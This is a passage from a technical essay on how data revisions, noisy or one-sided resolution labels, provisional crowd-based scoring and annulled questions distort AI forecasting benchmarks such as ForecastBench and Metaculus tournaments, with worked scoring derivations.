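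The starting value needs a date as well. ForecastBench's FRED questions ask whether a series will "have increased" since the forecast date, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) defines the comparison point as a reference value available on that date. A program that saved that value and later compared it with revised data would mix two versions of the series. The August revision also lowered May's job growth by 125,000. June employment as published on 1 August was therefore 111,000 below the May level published in July, although the revised series showed a gain of 14,000. The mixed comparison would have changed the label to No five weeks early. A stock split can cause a cruder error. Netflix split its stock ten for one in November 2025, and a program that compared the new price with one saved in October would have recorded a fall of about 90 per cent.

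Revisions matter more when the figures are close to the threshold. If a question template covers only whether a number has gone up, the threshold is the current value, and a small correction to a slow-moving series can change the answer. A revision to one series can also change several labels at once, since a question can be scored on more than one date. Murphy's test set of 200 ForecastBench dataset questions had 591 scored outcomes because most of the 7-, 30- and 90-day dates had passed.

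Conflict data pose a more systematic problem, because events are still being added after the period a question covers has ended. ACLED, the source of ForecastBench's riot and protest counts, publishes new data every week. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) compares weekly copies of the database from June 2024 to June 2025 to find when each event in Africa first appeared. According to the study, delays can distort conclusions about recent changes in the intensity of a conflict, which are the kind of changes ForecastBench's ACLED template covers.

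Late additions to ACLED could change the label on the question of whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its average over an earlier 360-day period. If the average were 20 and 22 riots took place, but ACLED had entered only 19 when the benchmark first resolved the question, the label would be No. It would become Yes once ACLED added the other three. The average comes from older and more complete data, so missing events mainly lower the recent count, and early labels on questions of this type should lean towards No. Corrections can also go the other way, for instance when ACLED deletes a duplicate, but late additions are a reason to expect a bias that payroll revisions need not have.

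The newest labels matter most on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which ranks new systems on dataset questions alone. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that a system typically appears there about ten days after submission, once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, so a seven-day outcome is then only about three days old. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median of the superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. By mid-April, only one did. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* attributes the change to more questions resolving after a small, noisy initial sample. That is the most likely explanation, though revised labels would also change the rankings. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an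 interest in the comparison.

Market labels seem much steadier. Dominus compared the difficulty values that ForecastBench published for 2,987 market questions on five consecutive days in August 2026, and none had changed. ForecastBench computes each value as the squared error of the market price, so a reversed label would have changed the value unless the price was exactly 0.5. Five days is too short to rule out occasional reversals, and the check does not cover dataset questions, where revisions matter more. Anyone who saved ForecastBench's public resolution files at intervals could count label reversals directly.

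### Crowd forecasts in place of outcomes

ForecastBench originally scored market questions that were still open against the previous day's crowd forecast, which created a third kind of label that can change. Karger and colleagues reasoned that crowd forecasts tend to move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches, so the squared difference between a forecast and the crowd's is a fair estimate of the eventual score.

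Suppose the crowd forecast stays at 0.30, and one system copies it while another forecasts 0.50. The true probability of the event affects their expected final scores but not their provisional scores.

| Forecast | Provisional score | Expected final score if the true chance is 0.30 | Expected final score if the true chance is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, copied from the crowd | 0 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
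| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the crowd forecast equals the true chance, the provisional score compares the two forecasters correctly, because both expected final scores are 0.21 higher than the provisional ones and the gap stays at 0.04. If the true chance is 0.50, the provisional score favours the wrong forecaster by the same margin. In general, for forecasts f₁ and f₂, a crowd forecast c and a true chance p, the provisional gap differs from the expected final gap by 2(p − c)(f₁ − f₂). The method therefore works well on average questions but fails on those where a forecaster knows something the crowd does not, which are the questions where a good forecaster would hope to stand out.

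Some versions of the models could easily copy the crowd forecast, because it was in their prompts. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers were typically within half a percentage point of it. An answer half a point away would have a provisional score of about 0.00003 if the crowd forecast did not move. A system could even do well by leaving market questions blank, because Karger and colleagues filled in missing answers with the crowd forecast from the due date. They conceded that some might call this overly generous, but the top models answered every question, so the rule had little effect on them.

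Provisional scores also made the results on a leaderboard look better than they would once the questions resolved. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected final score of 0.21 on an event with a 30 per cent chance, but its provisional score can be zero. A model with many open questions therefore had an advantage over one whose questions had mostly resolved, unless both had answered the same questions.

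In slides from April 2025, Karger and colleagues list 76 market questions behind the superforecasters' score and note that the unresolved ones were scored against the crowd. According to Dominus, only 57 market questions from that round had resolved by August 2026, so at least 19 of the 76 scores, or a quarter, were probably provisional in 2025.

The current tournament leaderboard, which produces the overall ranking, appears to have stopped scoring open markets. Dominus recomputed the superforecasters' market score from only the 57 resolved questions, using ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment, and got 75.58, which rounds to the published 75.6. The stability of the difficulty values also suggests that open markets are excluded, since their prices would have shifted those values every night.

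Scoring only resolved questions removes the reward for agreeing with the crowd, but it introduces another bias. As with the Starship launch, a question can resolve Yes early, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline. For example, a benchmark might have 100 questions with a deadline at the end of the year, each with a 20 per cent chance of Yes. If the events are spread evenly over the year, about ten questions will have resolved by the end of June, all of them Yes. At that point, a forecaster who correctly said 0.2 every time has a worse Brier score (0.64) than one who always said 0.5 (0.25). Once all the questions have resolved, the first forecaster has the better score, 0.16 against 0.25.

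*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) tests for this effect in real Metaculus data collected on 1 August 2024. Only 35 events, 1.7 per cent of the sample, had already happened although their scheduled resolution dates were still in the future. Including them visibly changed the forecasts' apparent calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities matched the frequency of Yes. ForecastBench may have a larger share of such questions, because it keeps adding questions with distant deadlines. Its comparison with the market price reduces the effect, because an early Yes usually worsens the market's score too.

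Under a stricter rule proposed by Paleka and colleagues, a backtest would use a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the evaluation. A live benchmark could do the same by waiting until a question's deadline has passed to score it, even if it resolves Yes early. ForecastBench's question about a human setting foot on Mars by 2030 would then not be scored until 2030, even if someone landed there next year.

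## What a wrong label does to an accuracy score

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9, the event happens, and the resolver records No, the squared error enters the average as 0.81 instead of 0.01. If d is the distance between the forecast and the true outcome (here 0.1), the true squared error is d², the recorded one is (1 − d)², and the wrong label adds 1 − 2d. A swapped label therefore raises the recorded error of a forecast on the right side of 0.5 and lowers it for one on the wrong side.

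### Random swaps and the Brier score

Suppose every label has a chance ε of being swapped, regardless of the question, outcome or forecast. The expected Brier score then rises by ε(1 − 2D), where D is the average absolute difference between the forecast and the correct outcome (0 or 1). A perfect forecaster (D = 0) therefore scores ε instead of 0, while a forecaster who always says 0.5 (D = 0.5) still scores 0.25.

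Wrong labels lower the best forecasters' scores the most. On ForecastBench's rescaled score, a forecaster with perfect foresight should earn 100, but would earn about 86 if 2 per cent of the labels were swapped. Its Brier score would rise from 0 to 0.02, and the square root of 0.02 is about 0.14. A typical system loses far less. One with a measured Brier score of 0.15 earns 61.3 and would earn about 62.4 with correct labels.

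That last figure relies on a shortcut for calibrated forecasters. When such a forecaster says f, the event happens with frequency f, at a distance of 1 − f, and fails to happen with frequency 1 − f, at a distance of f. The average distance is 2f(1 − f). The average squared error is f(1 − f)² + (1 − f)f², which simplifies to f(1 − f), exactly half as much. So D is twice the true Brier score B, and the measured score M is

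M = B + ε(1 − 4B) = ε + (1 − 4ε)B.

When a share ε of the labels is swapped at random, the gap between two calibrated forecasters is multiplied by 1 − 4ε, so it shrinks by 8 per cent if ε is 0.02. The corrected score is B = (M − ε)/(1 − 4ε), where M is the measured score. Bosse and colleagues published scores of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for GPT-5 on their machine-written questions. If 2 per cent of the labels were swapped, which is roughly what a small hand check suggests, the corrected scores are about 0.124 and 0.140. Random swaps at this rate make both models look worse than they are but barely change the gap between them, which is 0.015 before correction and about 0.016 after.

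This calculation assumes that labels are swapped at random, that they have no other errors, and that both models are calibrated. The third assumption is false, because both models tend to overestimate the probability of Yes. Bosse and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten bins and found that the average squared difference between forecast and recorded frequency was 0.013 for Gemini and 0.018 for GPT-5. Miscalibration of that size can shift either corrected score by at most about 0.006. Because both models err in the same direction, much of the shift should cancel out in the gap between their scores.

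Anyone who has the individual forecasts can avoid the calibration assumption. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, derived scores for weather forecasts that equal, on average, what the forecaster would have earned against the truth. With equal error rates in both directions and a recorded label y, the corrected Brier score for one question is

(f − y)² − ε(1 − 2|f − y|)/(1 − 2ε).

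At ε = 0.02, a forecast of 0.9 gets a corrected score of −0.007 if the label is Yes and 0.827 if it is No. Unlike a true squared error, the corrected score can be negative, but it is right on average. If the event happened, the label is Yes 98 per cent of the time and No 2 per cent, so the expected corrected score is 0.01, the true squared error. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, showed that the same kind of correction works for strictly proper scoring rules in general. It fails only if the two error rates, for true Yes and true No, add up to 1, because the label then carries no information about the event. The correction cannot identify which labels are wrong, so a forecaster can still get a worse score than it deserves because of which labels happened to be swapped.

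Ferro also warns that a change in the quality of the record can mask a real change in forecasting skill. It can also make skill appear to change when it hasn't. For example, a calibrated system with a true Brier score of 0.13 would score 0.154 on an older question set with 5 per cent of labels swapped, and 0.135 on a newer set with 1 per cent swapped. That apparent improvement is larger than the published gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and it would come entirely from more accurate labels.

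### Random swaps and the log score

Under the log score, a swapped label replaces the logarithm of f with the logarithm of 1 − f, or the other way round. The table shows how much a single swap lowers the score of a forecaster who gave the true outcome a high probability.

| Probability given to the true outcome | Rise in squared error | Fall in log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 |
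| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

Even one swapped label can change an average score by a large amount relative to the differences that researchers report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open-weight model with different scoring rules as the reward and tested them on 965 questions. The average log scores were −0.5132 for the copy trained on the log score and −0.5185 for the copy trained on the Brier score. Suppose a label was swapped on a question where the first copy had consistently given the truth 0.999 and the second had given it 0.5. The swap would lower the first copy's average by 0.0072 and leave the second's unchanged, which is enough to reverse their order. The drop could be larger if the study didn't limit every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999 for numerical stability, which keeps any single log score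 from falling below about −6.9.

Random label swaps lower a calibrated forecaster's expected log score by ε(2p − 1)ln(p/(1 − p)) on a forecast of p. At p = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the swaps lower it by 0.090, more than the 0.056 lost to the uncertainty of the event itself. The log score also has no equivalent of the Brier score's single shrinkage factor, because the loss from swaps depends on how many forecasts are near 0 and 1. Two calibrated forecasters with the same average log score can therefore lose different amounts.

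### The best forecast of a noisy label

A forecaster who knows that some labels are wrong can do better than report its true belief. If the event has probability p, the label will be Yes when the event happens and the resolver gets it right, or when the event fails to happen and the resolver gets it wrong. The probability of a Yes label is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p(1 − 2ε) + ε.

This forecast has the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule. It follows from the earlier formula for forecasting a platform's ruling when the resolver is equally likely to err whether the true answer is yes or no. At ε = 0.02, a belief of 0.9 becomes a forecast of 0.884, a belief of 0.999 becomes 0.979, and the best forecast always lies between 0.02 and 0.98.

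The adjustment is hardly worth making under the Brier score, because it improves the average score by at most ε², which is 0.0004 here. Under the log score, it improves the average by 0.044 for a belief of 0.999, about a hundred times as much.

Capping forecasts is a cruder way to get part of this gain. Paleka and colleagues give a toy example in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster reports them unchanged, while another raises any below t to t and lowers any above 1 − t to 1 − t. The best choice is t = 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which beats reporting the true probabilities by an average of 2ε − ln(1 + 2ε). At ε = 0.02, the caps are about 0.04 and 0.96 and the average gain is 0.0008, compared with 0.0014 for the full adjustment. Both gains are small because few questions in the example are near-certain. On a benchmark full of near-certain questions, the gains would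 be much larger, and a system could move up the leaderboard by capping its forecasts without being any better at forecasting.

Label noise also makes the Brier score penalise caution less and overconfidence more. If an event has a true chance of 0.9, a forecaster who says 0.8 and one who says 1.0 should both score 0.01 worse than an honest forecaster who says 0.9. With 2 per cent of labels swapped, the cautious one scores 0.007 worse and the overconfident one 0.013 worse. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) states the general rule that noise in the outcomes favours more spread-out forecasts. The shrinkage factor of 1 − 4ε therefore applies only between calibrated forecasters. It would shrink the gap between the cautious and honest forecasters by 8 per cent, but the gap here shrinks by about a third.

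### Errors in one direction

Resolvers are unlikely to mislabel Yes and No outcomes equally often. Recording a true Yes as No adds 2f − 1 to the squared error of a forecast f of Yes, so the error rises by 0.8 for a forecast of 0.9 and falls by 0.8 for a forecast of 0.1. Recording a true No as Yes adds 1 − 2f, which reverses the effects.

A resolver is especially likely to miss Yes events if it searches the web and treats a lack of reports as a No. Bosse and colleagues describe a question about whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under certain orders. To find the answer, the resolving agents needed to search a database properly. They found no news of such additions and got the question wrong. False Yes labels are more likely to come from questions where something close to the event happened, like the Nigerian lecturers' strike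 that began too early.

If a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, and the resolver misses a share m of Yes events but makes no other mistakes, events forecast at p should be labeled Yes only p(1 − m) of the time. The next table compares this with random label swaps for the same forecaster.

| Forecast | Yes labels with 2% random swaps | Yes labels if 10% of Yes events are missed |
|---|---|---|
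| 0.1 | 11.6% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 88.4% | 81% |

Randomly swapped labels make the forecaster look overconfident at both ends of the probability range, while Yes events wrongly recorded as No make it look biased towards Yes throughout. These missed events also lower the apparent base rate, the share of questions that resolve Yes. If a tenth of Yes events were missed, a true base rate of 32 per cent would appear as 28.8 per cent, and a forecaster whose forecasts average 32 per cent would seem to overestimate by about three percentage points.

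Bosse and colleagues conclude that all their models lean towards Yes, because the models' average forecasts ranged from 0.37 to 0.42 while 29.2 per cent of the questions resolved Yes. Missed events could account for only a little of that gap. For them to explain even the lowest average, the resolver would have had to miss about one Yes event in five, or nearly 120 questions, but the hand check found only one missed Yes in a sample of 100. Language models also lean towards Yes when people resolve the questions. Spiro (2026) found in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that three models from different companies overestimated the chance of Yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average across 568 Metaculus questions. The bias is therefore mostly real, although missed events may exaggerate it by about a point.

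One-sided errors can also improve everyone's scores while ranking the forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose each question in a set has a true chance of 0.30, and the resolver misses a tenth of the Yes events. The expected Brier score of an honest forecaster, who says 0.30, improves from 0.21 to 0.198. A forecaster who says 0.25 improves from 0.2125 to 0.1975 and moves narrowly ahead. The scores alone would give no reason to suspect a problem, because low Brier scores normally indicate good forecasts.

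Correcting for errors like these requires two error rates, one for Yes events and one for No events, and Ferro's method allows for that. The two rates can differ even if the resolver makes the same number of mistakes in each direction. If 30 of 100 questions have a true answer of Yes, and the resolver mislabels one Yes and one No, the error rate is 3.3 per cent on Yes events and 1.4 per cent on No events. The recorded base rate stays at 30 per cent, so comparing it with the average forecast would not reveal the errors.

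### Labels for questions that have no answer

When a question should have been annulled but was resolved anyway, there is no correct score to compare with, unlike when a label is swapped. The forecast's entire squared error is wrongly included in the accuracy score.

The harm from a doubtful label depends on how the resolver picks it. If the label is effectively a coin toss, a forecast of f has an expected squared error of 0.25 + (f − 0.5)². That is 0.41 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9, and the minimum is 0.25, for a forecast of 0.5. If a share s of labels are coin tosses, and those questions attract the same mix of forecasts as the rest, a calibrated forecaster's Brier score rises by s(0.5 − 2B), where B is the score with correct labels. With 2 per cent of coin-toss labels and a B of 0.13, the increase is about 0.005. Randomly reversing labels at half that rate would have the same effect, because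 a coin toss reverses the correct answer half the time.

A coin toss is probably a generous model, because a resolver will tend to record No when the required figures were never published. The squared error is then f², so a forecast of 0.1 adds 0.01 and a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.81, even though the question tested nothing. Like missed Yes events, these labels favour forecasters who lean towards No and make other forecasters look more biased towards Yes. An estimate of ε that counts only swapped labels omits this effect.

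### Errors that follow someone's opinion

Random errors affect similar forecasters equally, and with enough questions their effect on a comparison approaches the modest shrinkage already described. Errors that tend to agree with one forecaster bias the comparison in that forecaster's favor, and adding more questions does not remove this bias.

Let εᵢ be the chance that question i has a swapped label and dᵢ the forecaster's distance from the truth on it. The expected addition to the Brier score is the average of εᵢ(1 − 2dᵢ), which equals

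ε(1 − 2D) − 2 × covariance(εᵢ, dᵢ),

where ε is now the average error rate. The covariance is positive when labels are most likely to be wrong on the questions where the forecaster was furthest off. Suppose 2 per cent of labels are wrong, all of them on questions where the forecaster was 0.8 away from the truth. Its Brier score improves by 0.012. The same number of random swaps would have made a calibrated forecaster with a true score of 0.13 worse by about 0.010.

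Such errors can enter a benchmark in several ways. A script that resolves questions by rounding a market's closing price to yes or no favours the crowd and any system that imitates it. An AI resolver that finds little evidence may choose the outcome that seemed likely beforehand, which favours a forecaster built on the same model because it will have assigned that outcome a high probability too.

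Adding more AI resolvers helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three language models resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi. Each was right 81 to 82 per cent of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91 per cent of the time if the models' errors had been independent, but it was right only 82.9 per cent of the time. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77 per cent of the time. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy, because models that were confidently wrong persuaded others to abandon right answers. All three read the same search results, which explains some of the overlap, and stronger models would make fewer mistakes. But a panel's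 agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if its members' errors were independent.

Forecasting errors are correlated too. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors on the Metaculus questions. That figure overstates how similar the models' forecasts are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. If one forecaster always answered 0.3 and another always answered 0.4, their errors would be perfectly correlated.

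The concern is greatest when the same model both forecasts and resolves the questions. In Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro supplied the main resolving agents and was also the best forecaster. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models used as judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Unlike these judges, a resolver doesn't see the forecasts it will be used to score, so any favouritism would have to come from shared beliefs and blind spots.

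This probably could not have produced Gemini's whole lead. Suppose an event happened, Gemini had given it a probability of 0.1 and GPT-5 had given it 0.3, and the resolver recorded No. Gemini's squared error falls by 0.8 and GPT-5's by 0.4, so Gemini gains 0.4 on GPT-5. The lead of 0.015 over 1,494 scored questions amounts to about 22 points of squared error, so creating it would take about 56 such swaps, or nearly 4 per cent of all labels, all in Gemini's favour. The hand check suggests about half as many swaps in total, with no sign that they all favour one side. Shared blind spots might still account for part of the lead.

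Forecasters can also learn to repeat a resolver's mistakes. In image recognition, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found wrong labels on about 6 per cent of the standard ImageNet test images, most of them systematic confusions between similar things. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and did worse once people had corrected the labels. A forecasting model trained on thousands of machine-resolved questions could pick up the resolver's mistakes in the same way, for instance by learning that obscure bureaucratic events "never happen". If the test labels come from the same resolver, as they do in Turtel and colleagues' experiment, the model would score higher for repeating those mistakes.

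Correcting errors of this kind takes a lot of data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI weather models with a leading physics-based one, using two different records of past temperatures. The AI models scored better under one record, but under the other the two kinds of model were nearly level for moderate heat and the physics-based model scored better for the most extreme heat. The researchers then applied a correction that let the error rates vary with the forecast, sorting forecasts into ten bins and counting how often the two records disagreed in each. With that correction, the AI models scored better under both records. The corrected score is right on average, but it is no longer proper, so a forecaster could improve its score by misreporting its beliefs.

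Wessel and colleagues could count disagreements across a global temperature grid. To do the same, a forecasting benchmark would need a second, more trustworthy set of labels, and the comparison would have to reveal enough errors in every bin to estimate two rates. If a hand check of 100 questions finds only two swapped labels, at least eight of the ten bins have no detected errors.

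## Annulled and unresolved questions

When a question ends without an outcome, most benchmark builders delete it and every forecast on it. Spiro kept only Metaculus questions with a result coded 0 or 1. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) present FABench, a backtest of 287 questions, and drop any question whose outcome they cannot establish. Deletion is usually the best choice, but questions without an outcome are not a random sample, so deleting them can change which forecasters score well.

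### Why questions fail

The simplest cause of annulment is a source that lacks the answer. An expert who resolved 100 machine-written questions by hand for Bosse and colleagues found three that needed annulment, all for this reason. In one case, the US government shutdown had halted data collection. The other two questions were flawed from the start because the sources they named did not publish the required data. On Metaculus, some such questions can still be resolved, because administrators try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one unless the criteria forbid it.

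When a question's criteria are vague, two careful readers can reasonably interpret them differently, and one will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. Metaculus gives this as its main reason for withdrawing unclear questions. A gap in the wording often matters only when the outcome depends on it. For example, Polymarket's contract on its own US launch needed no definition of "live" until the company opened the platform to a small group of testers.

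Questions also rest on unstated assumptions, such as that an agency will keep its counting method or that an event will unfold in the usual way. A question about which of two carmakers will sell more cars next year has no answer if they merge in March. Metaculus notes that good questions are harder to write about the more distant future.

Some questions can realistically resolve Yes but not No. For example, if a question asks whether a company secretly read its users' messages last year, a leak or a confession would settle it as Yes, but hardly anything could prove that the company didn't. The question is therefore likely to either resolve Yes or be annulled.

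Metaculus also annuls some questions by design. In a conditional pair, it asks how likely B is if A happens and how likely B is if A doesn't happen. Once it is known whether A happened, Metaculus annuls the question whose condition turned out to be false. An annulment rate calculated from the site's data will look far too high if it includes these questions.

### How often it happens

| Questions | Asked | Annulled | Share |
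|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus bot tournament, first quarter of 2025 | 424 | 15 | 3.5% |
| Those also put to professionals | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Those copied from the Quarterly Cup, a public tournament | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| Metaculus professionals' questions, second quarter of 2025 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Metaculus bot tournament, spring 2026 | 327 | 30 | 9.2% |
| Those also put to professionals | 100 | 1 | 1% |
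| Bosse and colleagues, hand check | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Bosse and colleagues, automated resolver | 1,499 | 5 | 0.3% |

The last row shows that the resolver rarely annulled questions, but it doesn't show how many should have been annulled. The five questions missing from BTF-2's Yes and No counts may be the same five that the resolver annulled, since BTF-2 drew on the same question set.

Reporting varies even within one organisation. For the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus gives only the number of bot questions that were not annulled, 348, so readers cannot calculate an annulment rate from its report. For the last quarter of 2024, it reports 122 questions shared between bots and professionals and a comparison on "96 weighted questions". The difference does not establish that 26 questions were annulled, because Metaculus gives related questions less weight and 96 may be a sum of weights.

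Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8 per cent and their own at 3.9 per cent, and conclude that their system writes questions at least as well as people do. The difference is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because their estimate rests on three annulments and its 95 per cent interval, 1.1 to 8.4 per cent, includes the Metaculus figure. Their questions also all had deadlines within about three months, whereas many on Metaculus run for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise. The bot tournaments are a closer match, and their rates of 3.5 and 9.2 per cent fall on either side of the estimate.

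In spring 2026, Metaculus annulled 1 of the 100 questions that both professionals and bots answered, but 29 of the 227 (12.8 per cent) that only bots answered. It chose the shared questions at random, apart from some scheduling constraints, and a purely random draw would produce a split this uneven less than once in 5,000 tries. The most likely explanation is that the shared questions received more scrutiny. Ten experts had three days with each one and could discuss it in the comments, while the bots saw it only in the last hour and a half, so someone could spot a fault and have it repaired before any bot answered. Staff may also have checked those questions more carefully beforehand. The first quarter of 2025 shows a similar pattern, with 2 annulments among 100 shared questions and 13 among the other 324, but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If scrutiny is the reason, a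 good part of the 9 per cent annulment rate in spring 2026 was avoidable.

### Delete, fix a value or ask again

A benchmark can give every forecaster the same score on an annulled question, such as 0.25, instead of deleting it. The order of the forecasters stays the same, and the gaps between their average scores shrink slightly, by 9 per cent if 30 of 327 questions are scored this way. The only advantage over deletion is that the number of questions stays constant.

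Setting the outcome to one half, as Polymarket does when it pays 50 cents on each share, is worse. A forecast of 0.5 then has a squared error of 0, while one of 0.9 has 0.16, although the question tested neither. Forecasters who expect this rule should hedge. If a question has a chance a of annulment, and would otherwise resolve Yes with probability p, the best forecast is

(1 − a)p + a/2.

If 9 per cent of questions are annulled and scored as one half, a system that believes an event has a 0.9 probability gets its best expected score by forecasting 0.864. Randomly swapping labels at half the annulment rate, here 4.5 per cent, would create the same incentive to hedge. Settling annulled questions at the last market price, as Kalshi did for the Super Bowl halftime show, instead rewards forecasts close to the market's, and a system that copied that price would get a perfect score on those questions.

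Asking a question again works only while its outcome is still open. In the second quarter of 2025, many bots shared code that misread multiple-choice answers, and Metaculus relaunched the eight affected questions. Those questions were sound, but a question with flawed wording also needs to be rewritten. Forecasters on the new version have later information and less time to the deadline, so their scores should not be combined with scores on the original. In a backtest, the rewriter already knows what happened and could easily choose wording that fits the outcome.

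Metaculus sometimes clarifies a question while it is open, mostly early on, when people can still update their forecasts. These clarifications do little to help bots that have only one 90-minute window to forecast.

### When deletion favours someone

Suppose two forecasters' average scores differ by G on the surviving questions and would have differed by H on the annulled ones. If a share a of all questions was annulled, the gap on the full set would have been (1 − a)G + aH. Deleting the annulled questions gives a gap of G, which is wrong by a(G − H). If the gap would have been about the same on the annulled questions as on the rest, the error is close to zero, however hard those questions were. A shutdown that stops an agency from counting measles cases probably causes little error of this type, because the shutdown is unrelated to measles.

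The error is larger when annulment depends on the outcome, as it does with gaps in a question's wording. Clear successes and failures resolve normally, while near misses and half-completed events get withdrawn. A cautious forecast would often have done better than a confident one on the withdrawn questions. Broken premises have a similar effect because they tend to come with mergers, resignations and other events that a confident forecaster did not expect.

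Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the expected outcome occurs on 88 of them. Six of the 12 upsets are so messy that the organisers annul those questions. One forecaster always gives the expected outcome a probability of 0.88, which is exactly right, and another always gives it 0.95.

| Forecast | Brier score on all 100 | Brier score on the 94 that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.063 |
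| 0.95 | 0.111 | 0.060 |

Both scores improve substantially, and the overconfident forecaster moves ahead. Asking more questions would not help, because the organisers would keep removing the same type of outcome.

Nobody has measured this effect in a real tournament. Metaculus could do so for spring 2026 by comparing the forecasts on the 30 annulled questions with those on the other 297. If the bots disagreed much more or were unusually confident on the annulled questions, deleting them would be a concern.

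Refusals cause a related problem. In FABench, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some questions, mostly political ones, and Wang and colleagues score each run on the questions it answered. A model that refuses questions may therefore be scored on an easier or harder set than other models, whereas an annulled question is removed for every model.

### How much the missing questions could hide

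Even without knowing anything about the annulled questions, one can limit the damage. A squared error lies between 0 and 1, so if a forecaster has a Brier score of B on the surviving questions, its score on the full set must lie between (1 − a)B and (1 − a)B + a. For a forecaster with a score of 0.15 on 297 questions and 30 missing, the limits are

297 × 0.15 / 327 = 0.136 and (297 × 0.15 + 30) / 327 = 0.228.

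The numbers are illustrative, since FutureEval does not use the Brier score. The range is wide, but a score at its top end would require the forecaster to have been certain and wrong 30 times. If the average squared error on the annulled questions had instead been 0.30, twice that of the others, the full-set score would be 0.164.

The uncertainty can be much smaller in a comparison between two forecasters, because both are scored against the same outcome. If they gave forecasts f₁ and f₂, changing the outcome from No to Yes changes the gap in their squared errors by 2|f₁ − f₂|. If two systems' forecasts differed by 0.1 on every annulled question, the gap in their average squared error over the full question set would be uncertain over a range of 0.018 at the spring 2026 annulment rate, and 0.007 at the early 2025 rate. The two Gemini versions that Liptay and colleagues compared were only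 0.009 apart, so the higher rate could matter. Organisers can calculate this range without deciding any disputed outcomes, as long as they keep the forecasts on annulled questions.

The log score has no such limit, so annulling one question can hide an arbitrarily large loss. One question was missing from the professionals' set in spring 2026. A swing of 139 points against them on that question, as large as the one in the earlier FutureEval example, would have erased their average lead of 1.25 points.

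### Credit for foreseeing an annulment

Deleting a failed question gives no credit to a forecaster who foresaw the failure, which can seem unfair. Someone who realised in October 2025 that the shutdown would prevent the government from measuring unemployment that month understood the situation better than someone who was choosing between 4.3 and 4.4 per cent.

Benchmarks could reasonably collect forecasts of annulment to find bad questions early, but should keep them out of the accuracy score. Scoring annulment as a third possible answer would mainly reward skill at predicting what administrators will do and finding flaws in their drafting. It could also dominate the score. If 9.2 per cent of questions fail, a forecaster who always gives annulment a 9.2 per cent chance has a Brier score of 0.083 on that part of the test, and perfect foresight would reduce it to zero. A system that achieved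 an eighth of that improvement would gain 0.010, more than the gap between the two Gemini versions, without knowing any more about the events.

When a source's possible failure to publish is itself interesting, the question writer can include it in the resolution criteria, for example with "resolves No if the agency publishes no unemployment figure by 31 December". Forecasters who anticipate a shutdown that prevents publication then get credit under the ordinary rules. However, a No could then mean either that unemployment was low or that the figure was not published.

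Deleting annulled questions rewards forecasters who anticipate annulment, because only the surviving questions are scored. Suppose an event has a 30 per cent chance, and the organisers would annul the question 20 per cent of the time if it happened but 2 per cent of the time if it didn't. About 26 per cent of the surviving questions would resolve Yes, so the best forecast is 0.26. This distortion is small, but it is extreme for a question that can only resolve Yes or be annulled. If such a question survives, it resolves Yes, so the best forecast is close to 1 even if the event is unlikely. Metaculus warns that such questions create bad incentives unless it annuls them, which implies that it should annul them even when evidence for a Yes turns up.

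### Questions that survive because they resolved early

Backtests normally include only old questions that have already resolved, and the fact that a question has resolved can reveal its answer.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a question that someone might have asked in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so someone building a benchmark in 2025 would find the question resolved to No and might include it. But nobody could have confirmed a Yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a model can use the 2025 test date to rule out Yes without any information about her health. For most questions with a deadline, early resolution instead indicates Yes. Halawi and colleagues' dataset includes a question on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was Yes.

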